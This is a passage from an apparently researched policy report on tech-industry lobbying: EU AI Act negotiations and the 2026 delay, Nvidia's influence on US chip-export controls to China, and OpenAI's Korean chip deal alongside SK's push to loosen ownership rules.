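The three governments lost on the legal form, the tiers and the penalties, but did better on how much the law demands of most developers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators removed most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. The group counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold for the upper tier in March 2024. Training runs have grown since, so that tier now covers more models without any change to the law.

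Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis pointed to "significant improvements on the finish line". Both remarks are consistent with a successful lobbying campaign, but they would also make sense as reassurance to customers and investors about a law that was certain to pass.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Mistral had argued for lighter rules partly for the sake of a European industry independent of American companies, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end. Those companies may have been leaving the lobbying to Mistral, but this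 does not show that Microsoft and Mistral had agreed on it.

### What the meeting registers count

The EU publishes more about such contacts than most governments do. Commissioners, their advisers and the heads of Commission departments must list their meetings with lobbyists, and since 2025 the rule has also covered other managers. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The group's article omits the number of meetings and the criteria for counting a meeting as "on AI" or a guest as "corporate".

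Even with a clear rule, such a count treats a short courtesy call the same as a long negotiation. It also leaves out meetings with national governments, such as the dinner at the Élysée. The figure of 12 German meetings for Aleph Alpha partly fills that gap, but it covers only one company. Without the same count for trade unions or universities, it cannot show that Aleph Alpha had more access than others.

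The Commission sometimes also publishes a summary of what the visitor wanted. It released a read-out within three days of Mensch's meeting with the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, on 24 February 2026. Comte and Crofts (2026) reported that the read-out recorded Mensch's view that competition in AI depends on access to "sufficient electricity" and "quality data". The Canadian read-out of Trudeau's meeting with Amodei and other executives gave no comparable account of the visitors' views.

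### The campaign for a pause

The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and those for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026. Companies were to show they met the high-risk duties mainly by following technical standards, which turn broad legal requirements such as "accuracy" into tests that engineers can run. European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing these standards.

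The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause in the rules, in June 2025. He called them "confusing" because they were coming into force without common standards, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). Here a leader prompted a company campaign. Johannes Schildt, the founder of a Swedish health-technology company, told the start-up news site Sifted that Kristersson's stand had inspired him to draft an open letter from start-up founders.

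A larger letter followed on 3 July. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that 46 executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for a two-year "clock-stop". It would cover the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start within a month. Mensch, who signed for Mistral, had called the law manageable the year before.

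The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The coalition had presented itself that February at a summit Macron hosted in Paris, and talks with von der Leyen and several national leaders were to follow. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who signed the letter for the coalition, had also launched the 2023 letter with O.

The executives were joining a discussion already under way. A month earlier the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), and the letter welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement. The American government was also applying pressure, and in February Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" European regulation. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI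 Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission did not offer a general delay in its first response, and that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, discussed only when to apply the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

### The digital omnibus

By November the Commission had changed course. It prepared a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws, and a leaked draft proposed postponing the high-risk duties. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission presented the package, Macron and the new German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, both welcomed the delay at a summit in Berlin, as heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reported. The draft already existed, so their speeches cannot have produced it, but their support made it easier for the proposal to pass in the Council.

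Merz then asked for more when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial fair, on 19 April 2026. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that he promised to push for exempting industrial AI "where possible" from a "regulatory straightjacket". According to heise online, he was meeting demands from industry. The engineering company Siemens, whose stand he was due to visit the next morning, wanted an end to what it called "double regulation", since existing EU product laws already cover many machines. The German Federal Government's English summary, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), includes his remarks on how AI will help industry but omits the promise.

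Four days after the speech, the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The next trilogue collapsed over the same issue. The centre-right group in Parliament, which includes Merz's party, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own product laws instead of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had written to their colleagues in the European Parliament the day before, urging them to resist. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

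The two sides settled in time for Parliament and the Council to adopt the omnibus in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, although the Commission may add AI safety requirements to the machinery law. So Merz won part of what he had promised in Hanover. Lawmakers also tightened parts of the Act, adding prohibitions and giving a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

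Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules but did not give developers of general-purpose models the pause they had sought. While the omnibus was under negotiation, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's public register, had asked lawmakers to suspend the general-purpose rules until at least August 2028 "rather than limiting the delay to the high-risk regime alone". Industrial companies, most of which buy AI rather than build the largest models, gained more from this round than Mistral or OpenAI did.

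Supporters of the delay have a good argument about standards. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, warned in *Help Europe Lead in AI* that most of the standards would arrive after the duties began. Until then, a large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague requirement, but a firm of ten people may have to guess what it means. That problem would justify some delay even if no executive had written to von der Leyen.

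The competitiveness argument is weaker, partly because of O's own testimony. He complained to the French inquiry that rules based on computing power burden small developers and ignore whether a model's uses are dangerous. But he said the first problem for European AI companies was money, because few European investors can supply the billions that a growing developer needs. He also regretted the delay to the high-risk rules. His new company sells its educational AI products to parents, and he said strict rules should apply when companies give AI to children, even though such rules did not help his business.

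Critics object to both the content of the change and how the Commission made it. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, experts and campaign groups told lawmakers that the omnibus went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission had described and had not followed basic democratic procedures. The Act also provides for an advisory forum to give civil society a formal voice, but in spring 2026, seven months after applications closed, the Commission had still not set it up. The shortage of standards does not address these complaints. It also does not explain why machinery was moved to another law, because late standards are a reason to postpone a duty, not to change which law applies. The public campaign by Merz and German industry is the more likely explanation for that move.

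## Nvidia and American controls on chip exports to China, 2025 to 2026

An American president can tighten or loosen controls on chip exports without a vote in Congress, sometimes with only a letter to one company, whereas a company that wanted to change the AI Act had to win over several governments and a parliament. Access to the president is therefore very valuable to Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Nvidia is not a frontier AI developer, but its case is relevant because American policy on selling those chips to China changed repeatedly around the time of meetings between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Donald Trump. Three times in 2025, the government changed course within five days of an occasion when the two men met or could have met, and one of those changes went against Nvidia.

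### How the controls work

The Biden administration began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China in 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The administration feared that China would use the chips to strengthen its AI and its armed forces. To get a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, stating the product, buyer and intended use. BIS consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case" review officials weigh each one. A president can therefore open a market by changing the review standard, without abolishing the licence requirement.

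BIS can also notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular product now needs a licence. Officials do not have to publish a rule first, so a change made this way within days of a meeting is weaker evidence that they had the text ready beforehand.

The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Since late 2023, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to score well below that.

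| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, 16-bit | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | about 2,250 trillion |
| Score under the export rules | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
| Data read from memory per second | 4.0 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes | about 8 terabytes |

The H20 was a poor chip for training large models but a good one for running them. The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast, which matters most for training. The gap is much smaller for inference, or running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, that is 70 gigabytes per token. Serving one user at a time, an H20 could do this at most 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times.

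### The argument over selling to China

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The argument for the first principle is that switching to another chipmaker's software is hard. Chinese developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, which is much easier to use than the equivalent from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. As long as they can buy from Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its products or sell them abroad. A ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei without competition from Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* quotes Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, saying more crudely that the aim was to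 get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

Huang's opponents think that computing power is America's main lead over China and that selling China chips gives that lead away. They think Huawei could not soon fill the gap if those sales stopped, because it cannot make enough chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, reported in July 2025 that American officials expected Huawei to produce 200,000 AI chips that year, while others estimated 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips since January. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also treats preserving the American lead in AI as critical.

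Which side is right depends largely on how fast Huawei can grow and whether Beijing will let Chinese firms stay dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group doubted that Beijing would. It also saw a flaw in the policy of selling China chips that roughly matched Huawei's best, because each advance by Huawei would oblige Washington to permit a better Nvidia chip, giving Beijing another reason to support Huawei.

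### The dinner of April 2025

Pressure to restrict the H20 grew from January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled American ones. On 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported that officials had spent months preparing new controls and could have imposed them that week. Two unnamed sources said that the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner, and one of them said that Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres.

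NPR published that story on 9 April. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement publicly the next day. Fortune (2025) interpreted the reported pause and the restriction as mixed messages from the administration.

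Given the filing, either the pause lasted less than five days or the sources were describing a plan that had already changed. In either case, Huang did not keep the H20 on sale. Feng and Allyn could not establish that he had spoken to Trump at the Mar-a-Lago dinner, and they said the loss of many senior staff at BIS might also have caused a delay. Rhodium Group points out that Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% on the day of the letter, shortly after China had restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

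Nvidia (2025) reported that the restriction led to a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

### The July meeting and the return of the H20

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July and then left for China. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House* reported that Huang had made his case to Trump and Lutnick. The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) noted that neither Nvidia nor the White House had published an account of the meeting. Two people familiar with the meeting said that it lasted nearly an hour, that Huang argued for American technology as the global standard, and that Trump agreed during the meeting to let Nvidia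 sell the chips in China again.

The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the Downing Street meeting of 2023 or Mistral's dinner at the Élysée. Huang's request was public, the decision was reportedly made during the meeting, and officials then justified it with what Rhodium Group calls Nvidia's "basic argument".

But officials also gave explanations unrelated to Huang. Lutnick linked the decision to a deal in which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets. Others said, for the first time, that the April restriction had been a bargaining chip all along. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate after trade talks in London in June that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". If Lutnick was right, Bessent's assurance held for only a few weeks, and Huang may have been lobbying for a decision that the trade negotiations had already made likely.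 The bargaining-chip explanation is also hard to reconcile with the April letter, which gave a security reason, and the administration had a motive to present its reversal as planned.

### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

In August Trump said Nvidia could sell the H20 in China if it gave the government 15% of the revenue. "So we negotiated a little deal," he told reporters, after calling the chip obsolete. *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*, a WIRED article from that month, called the arrangement "legally dubious". The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a charge on export sales looks very much like one. Both critics and supporters of the controls had reason to object, because giving the Treasury a share of the revenue does not reduce any risk the chip poses to national security.

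Nvidia had asked for permission to sell and never offered a payment in its public case, so the 15 per cent share is better evidence of Trump's bargaining than of Nvidia's influence. The government granted licences that month, but they brought in only about $60 million of revenue, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report. The 15 per cent share of that would be about $9 million. Beijing could discourage purchases, including through 2024 energy-efficiency rules that, according to Rhodium Group, technically barred new H20 installations.

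### The H200 decision of December 2025

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. On 3 December Huang talked to Trump about export controls and then went to Capitol Hill. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters there that Nvidia could not keep offering China degraded chips because "they won't accept that". Five days later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

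The decision matches Huang's request quite closely. Nvidia had weakened the H20 for the Chinese market, while the H200 was a full-strength chip, though a generation old. Huang did not get permission to sell Blackwell. There was also a commercial reason to move up from the H20, since China was hardly buying any, and offering it would have been useless as a concession in trade negotiations.

In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. The rule also covered AMD's MI325X, so Huang's lobbying did not win Nvidia an advantage over its main American competitor. The chips are made in Asia, but the licences require them to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff when they arrive. The government probably chose this route to avoid the constitutional problem with the August deal.

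Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, then pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, the case-by-case review promised in the January rule may have been fairly brief.

### Approved but mostly unsold

By May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s in China. The White House at first left Huang out of the group of executives it was taking to Beijing that month for Trump's visit to Xi. Semafor reported that Republicans who favour a hard line on China had criticised the H200 decision, and that Huang's presence might have revived the quarrel. After several news stories about the omission, Huang boarded Air Force One. A former Taiwanese legislator told Semafor that Trump wanted him at the table as a "bargaining chip". That description may be unfair to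 Huang, because he had his own reasons to go.

In July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had begun but were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was now the obstacle. In August James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that China had approved the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, but that each had to keep most of its permitted chips outside the mainland. Nvidia (2026) told investors that month that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Its shipments to China came to less than 1% of a quarter's data-centre revenue of $89 billion. It had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

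In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that show how much approvals had exceeded sales. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

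The number of chips approved for sale exceeds the higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, which supports the opponents' claim that American sales could greatly increase China's computing power. The small number of deliveries supports Rhodium Group's doubt about Huang's theory, because Beijing refused to let its companies become dependent on American chips when it had the chance. Huang's supporters can answer that years of American restrictions taught Beijing to behave this way. They may be right, but selling chips now would not help.

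By then Nvidia had little need for the Chinese market. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Huang before the Senate

On 3 December 2026, exactly a year after he discussed export controls with Trump, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He had resigned the month before and then returned to his post. The senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips and may have diverted them to China, and about his relationship with one of its former executives. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential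 information.

Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he now believed, with regret, that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. Scott also pointed out that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a gap that licences for shipping chips cannot close alone.

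Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a main question was how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". In her opening statement, she accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang wrote in his statement that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. This is true as a matter of law, but he did not mention his meetings at the White House to seek a change in the policy.

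### How much Huang changed

The trade talks are the best alternative explanation for the H20 decision, and events since 2025 have made it stronger. Around the time of that decision, Washington also withdrew controls on chip-design software, which Nvidia does not sell. In June 2026 the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and a maker of memory chips, from the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American goods, and BIS will probably refuse it. AsiaOne reported that the administration was trying to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". An administration this reluctant to provoke Beijing might well have released the H20 eventually, even if Huang had not asked.

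Huang also had allies inside the White House. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sat in on the July meeting and supported him, and may have done much of the persuading beforehand. But Sacks had held his post since the start of the administration, and his views did not prevent the April letter. The London trade talks had ended a month before the H20 decision. Sacks and the talks help explain why Trump was ready to change his mind, but the meeting better explains why he did so on 10 July. Even so, Huang's travel plans may have set the date, since he was about to leave for Beijing and wanted something to announce there.

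Huang therefore probably influenced the July decision, or at least its timing and the argument officials used to defend it. He likely influenced the H200 decision too, but his effect is harder to separate from that of the summit with Xi, where chips had already come up. Trump set the financial terms both times and did not allow sales of Blackwell chips. Xi's government then blocked most of the permitted sales, which Huang's access to the White House could not prevent.

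## South Korea, 2025: investment talks and a change to ownership rules

When Sam Altman of OpenAI met President Lee Jae-myung in Seoul on 1 October 2025, he brought a very large order for Korean memory chips, which the government wanted. According to the presidential office, it was Lee who raised a change in the law to loosen rules on how South Korea's family-run business groups own and finance their companies. OpenAI had taken no known position on those rules. But the chairmen of Samsung and SK, the two groups that would make the chips, also attended the meeting, and the business lobby headed by SK's chairman had asked for looser rules in 2023.

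### The meeting of 1 October

Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, briefed reporters the same day. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 900,000 Wafers Ordered Monthly by OpenAI*, Altman had just signed partnerships with Samsung and SK to supply Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. In the closed-door talks that followed, Lee told officials they could consider easing the separation of industrial and financial capital, the principle that keeps industrial groups out of banking and much other finance, but he wanted safeguards against "monopolistic abuses". Kim said the reason was the size of OpenAI's order. To fill it, Samsung and SK would "theoretically need to build about two new factories", and even their large profits might not cover the cost.

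Kim gave reporters more detail than most read-outs do, describing both what Altman wanted and what Lee offered. He did not say that Altman had asked for any change in the law, although OpenAI would benefit if a change helped its suppliers expand faster. The Asia Business Daily reported that Lee repeated the idea to his senior aides the next day, as an exception for AI.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding, usually a non-binding document, with the science ministry that day. The order was for up to 900,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips). Samsung and SK would have to double their production lines to supply it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Spurs Separation Rule Relaxation Debate... Ministries Divided on the Issue*. But "up to" sets no minimum, and Kim also hedged with the word "theoretically".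 OpenAI also planned two data centres with Samsung and SK in remote regions, under "tentative agreements" (Son, 2025, *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*). Samsung companies planned a floating data centre for Stargate, though the business newspaper Financial News expected it to be overseas.

Progress since then is hard to see, and it is unclear whether anyone has begun to build either data centre. Lee and Altman met again in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, and Han wrote for the Korean news outlet Edaily that OpenAI had been "exploring ways to collaborate" since it signed the memorandum. Altman also talked to Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at OpenAI's headquarters. *Lee Jae-yong Meets with Altman at OpenAI Headquarters* (Song, 2026) says they probably discussed chip supply but did not disclose the agenda.

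President Lee's strategy relied on other companies besides OpenAI. He wanted South Korea to become an "irreplaceable" part of the AI supply chain (Nguyen, 2026). He also wanted the country to use AI widely, which required other companies' chips. Nvidia had announced in October 2025 that it would supply some. In San Francisco, Lee told Nvidia's chief, Huang, that he hoped Huang would play a greater role in the country's investment drive (The Korea Times, 2026).

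### Two rules and the cost of a chip plant

South Korea industrialised through *chaebol*, large groups of companies controlled by their founding families. Governments relied on a few of them to speed up growth and exploit economies of scale (OECD, 2018).

The separation rule dates from 1982. Lawmakers feared that a chaebol with its own bank or insurer would treat it as a "private coffer" and make it lend to struggling sister companies whether or not they could repay. If the group then collapsed, the bank might fail too. Several laws enforce the rule. An industrial company may own no more than 4% of a bank, and a general holding company (one that exists mainly to own shares in non-financial businesses) may not own financial subsidiaries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Out-of-Place Debate Over Easing the Separation Between Finance and Industry*. Parliament has made exceptions before,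 such as letting industrial companies hold up to 34% of the voting shares in internet-only banks.

A different rule mattered most to SK, although the Korean debate often treated the two as one. The Fair Trade Act limits how many tiers of companies a holding company can control. The Korea Times' *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?* (2025) explains how this limit applies to SK. SK Inc., the holding company, owns 31.5% of the investment firm SK Square, which owns 20.07% of the memory chipmaker SK hynix. SK hynix may have a Korean subsidiary only if it owns 100% of it.

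The rule exists because each tier lets a family control more with less money. Through this chain, SK Inc. has a claim on about 6.3% of SK hynix's profits (0.315 × 0.2007). If SK hynix could control a plant company with half of its shares, SK Inc. would have a claim on about 3.2% of that company's profits, but SK would still decide how to run it.

The same rule prevents outside investors from putting money into a plant company. If a plant company needs 20 trillion won (about $14 billion) from its owners, SK hynix must now provide all of it. If the minimum stake were 50%, SK hynix could put in a little over 10 trillion, take the rest from pension funds and remain in control. SK hynix could borrow instead, but that would add to its debt and interest payments. It could also issue new shares, but SK Square's stake in it is barely above the 20% that the law requires. If SK Square bought none of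 the new shares, issuing shares equal to 0.35% of the existing total would bring its stake down to that limit.

SK therefore preferred to have a special-purpose company, partly owned by financial investors, build a plant and lease it to SK hynix. This kind of leasing counts as finance, so the plan also needed an exception to the separation rule. Samsung has no holding company of this type and would gain little from a lower ownership minimum.

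### SK's earlier requests

The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry called for looser rules in October 2023, two years before the meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sangui "Relaxation of Holding Company Separation of Banking and Industry"*. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, also heads SK. The chamber accepted the ban on owning banks but wanted holding companies to be free to own other financial firms. Its best argument was that the rules were inconsistent. Groups without a holding company could own insurers and securities firms, and seven of them owned 117 financial companies in total, while groups that had adopted the more transparent holding-company structure could own none. The chamber also objected to the rules on minimum shareholdings.

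Three weeks before Altman arrived, the government had set out its own plan for a 150 trillion won fund for advanced industries, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). Chey and Altman had already met in Seoul that February, according to Metro Seoul's *OpenAI accelerates South Korea alliances*.

Altman's visit therefore probably brought forward a change for which there was already demand. Lee could present a concession to a very rich group as necessary to secure a national opportunity, and ministers were openly discussing the rule within weeks. Chey, rather than Altman, had a known interest in the rule, and Financial News' *Even Without Relaxing the Separation of Industrial and Financial Capital* (2025) reports that he had asked the president in person to change it. The newspaper does not date that conversation,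 which may have taken place on 1 October with Altman present.

The chamber followed up on 16 October by asking parliament to let industrial companies own asset managers. It cited Intel, which had built a plant in a 51:49 venture with the investment firm Apollo. In November Chey took the case to the leaders of the main opposition party, Financial News (2025) reported.

### The competition chief's resistance

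Joo Byung-ki, the head of South Korea's competition authority, the Fair Trade Commission, at first went along with the president. He said on 14 October that he would consider easing the rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Joo Byungki of the Fair Trade Commission* (2025). Two weeks later he told lawmakers that officials were preparing measures "as the President has said", the newspaper reported.

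Joo's tone changed in November. He said it was not proper to consider loosening a principle that had stood for decades "due largely to complaints from only a few companies", and called doing so a "last card", according to PYMNTS. He wanted companies to try retained profits, bonds and the capital markets first. By 18 December he had "effectively halted" discussion of easing the separation rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCCI Calls for Regulatory Relief at Meeting*.

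The campaign group Solidarity for Economic Reform agreed with Joo that SK hynix should use its profits and loans first, then issue shares. It also objected to who would bear the risk, arguing that if the new national fund invested in a plant company, the public might receive only lease payments while SK hynix and Chey kept the large profits from the chips. Jeon Sung-in, a professor at Hongik University, warned that looser rules could help families pass control to their heirs illegally.

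SK hynix replied that waiting for profits would take too long. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said it took three years just to bring in and set up equipment before a plant could earn anything, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Nojung*. Dataconomy's *SK Hynix urges South Korea to ease investment rules for tech sovereignty* (2025) reported that the company's cost estimate for its cluster of plants at Yongin, near Seoul, had also risen from 120 trillion to 600 trillion won.

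SK hynix's next steps give the critics some support. By February 2026 it had committed 31 trillion won to its first Yongin plant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In*. In March it was reportedly planning to raise 10 to 15 trillion won by selling new shares in the United States, which SK had seemed keen to avoid (Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Weighs US Float to Raise Up to $10 Billion* (2026)). SK hynix did not need the new ownership rule for either step. Still, the two sums together are less than a tenth of 600 trillion won, so SK may be right that it cannot finance the whole cluster this way.

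### From the president's remark to the law

Ministers settled on a narrower plan than Lee's remark had suggested. On 11 December 2025 the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, promised not to touch the separation rule "at all". His ministry proposed at the same briefing to lower the 100% minimum to just over 50%. The Korea Times had reported two days earlier that the change would apply only to advanced industries, and that the package would also let groups such as SK do some financial leasing. The package was close to what SK wanted, and the leasing exception seems to conflict with Koo's promise.

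Parliament first passed the Semiconductor Special Act, on 29 January 2026. The act lets the state support power, water and roads for chip clusters and eases permits, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026). A bill to allow the 50% stake followed in July, as Wang (2026) reported in *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors*. It had apparently not become law by late November.

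Meanwhile Joo's commission kept enforcing the separation rule. On 18 November 2026 it ordered the builder Hanshin to correct a breach of the limits on holding companies' control of financial firms, according to Edaily's *'금산분리 규정 위반' 한신공영, 공정위 시정명령* (2026). It had also drafted stricter rules against the misuse of venture funds and special-purpose companies, The Asia Business Daily reported. In October Joo defended a plan to raise holding companies' minimum stake in listed subsidiaries from 30% to 50%. Older holdings such as SK Square's come under the 20% minimum. He accepted that the plan might make it harder for companies to raise money, according to Edaily's *주병기 “상장 자·손자회사 의무지분율 50%로…중복상장 유인 줄어들 것”* (2026).

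The government also had its own aim for the change SK had sought. By July 2026, it and the ruling party wanted the lower ownership minimum to apply only to chip plants outside the capital region, according to Edaily's *증손회사 규제 완화해 호남 팹 속도 낸다* (2026). *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026) reports that in October the party introduced a separate bill to support an 800 trillion won chip cluster in the south-west, and promised to leave out the labour law exemptions that unions opposed. If the final law keeps the regional limit, SK hynix could bring outside investors into plants where the government wants them, but not into the Yongin cluster, which is inside the capital region and whose cost the company had used to argue for the change.

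## The American executive order called off hours before signing, May 2026

Donald Trump dropped a finished executive order on 21 May 2026, the day he was due to sign it, reportedly after a former adviser telephoned him that morning. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so one conversation can be enough to stop it. Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. In South Korea, by comparison, nine months passed between President Lee's remark about ownership rules and a bill in parliament. Both versions of Trump's order are public, and several news organisations reconstructed the hours before the cancellation, so readers can compare what people asked for with what they got.

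### Why the White House drafted an order

Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI at the start of his term and had since avoided regulating the industry. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Mythos, because hackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. Trump then said in a Fox News interview that there should be regulations around AI, according to an NPR report carried by the Alaska radio station KYUK (2026).

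Trump's officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that departments also competed for the work. The Commerce Department, which already tested models with the developers' consent through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wanted to stay in charge, but the intelligence agencies also wanted the role.

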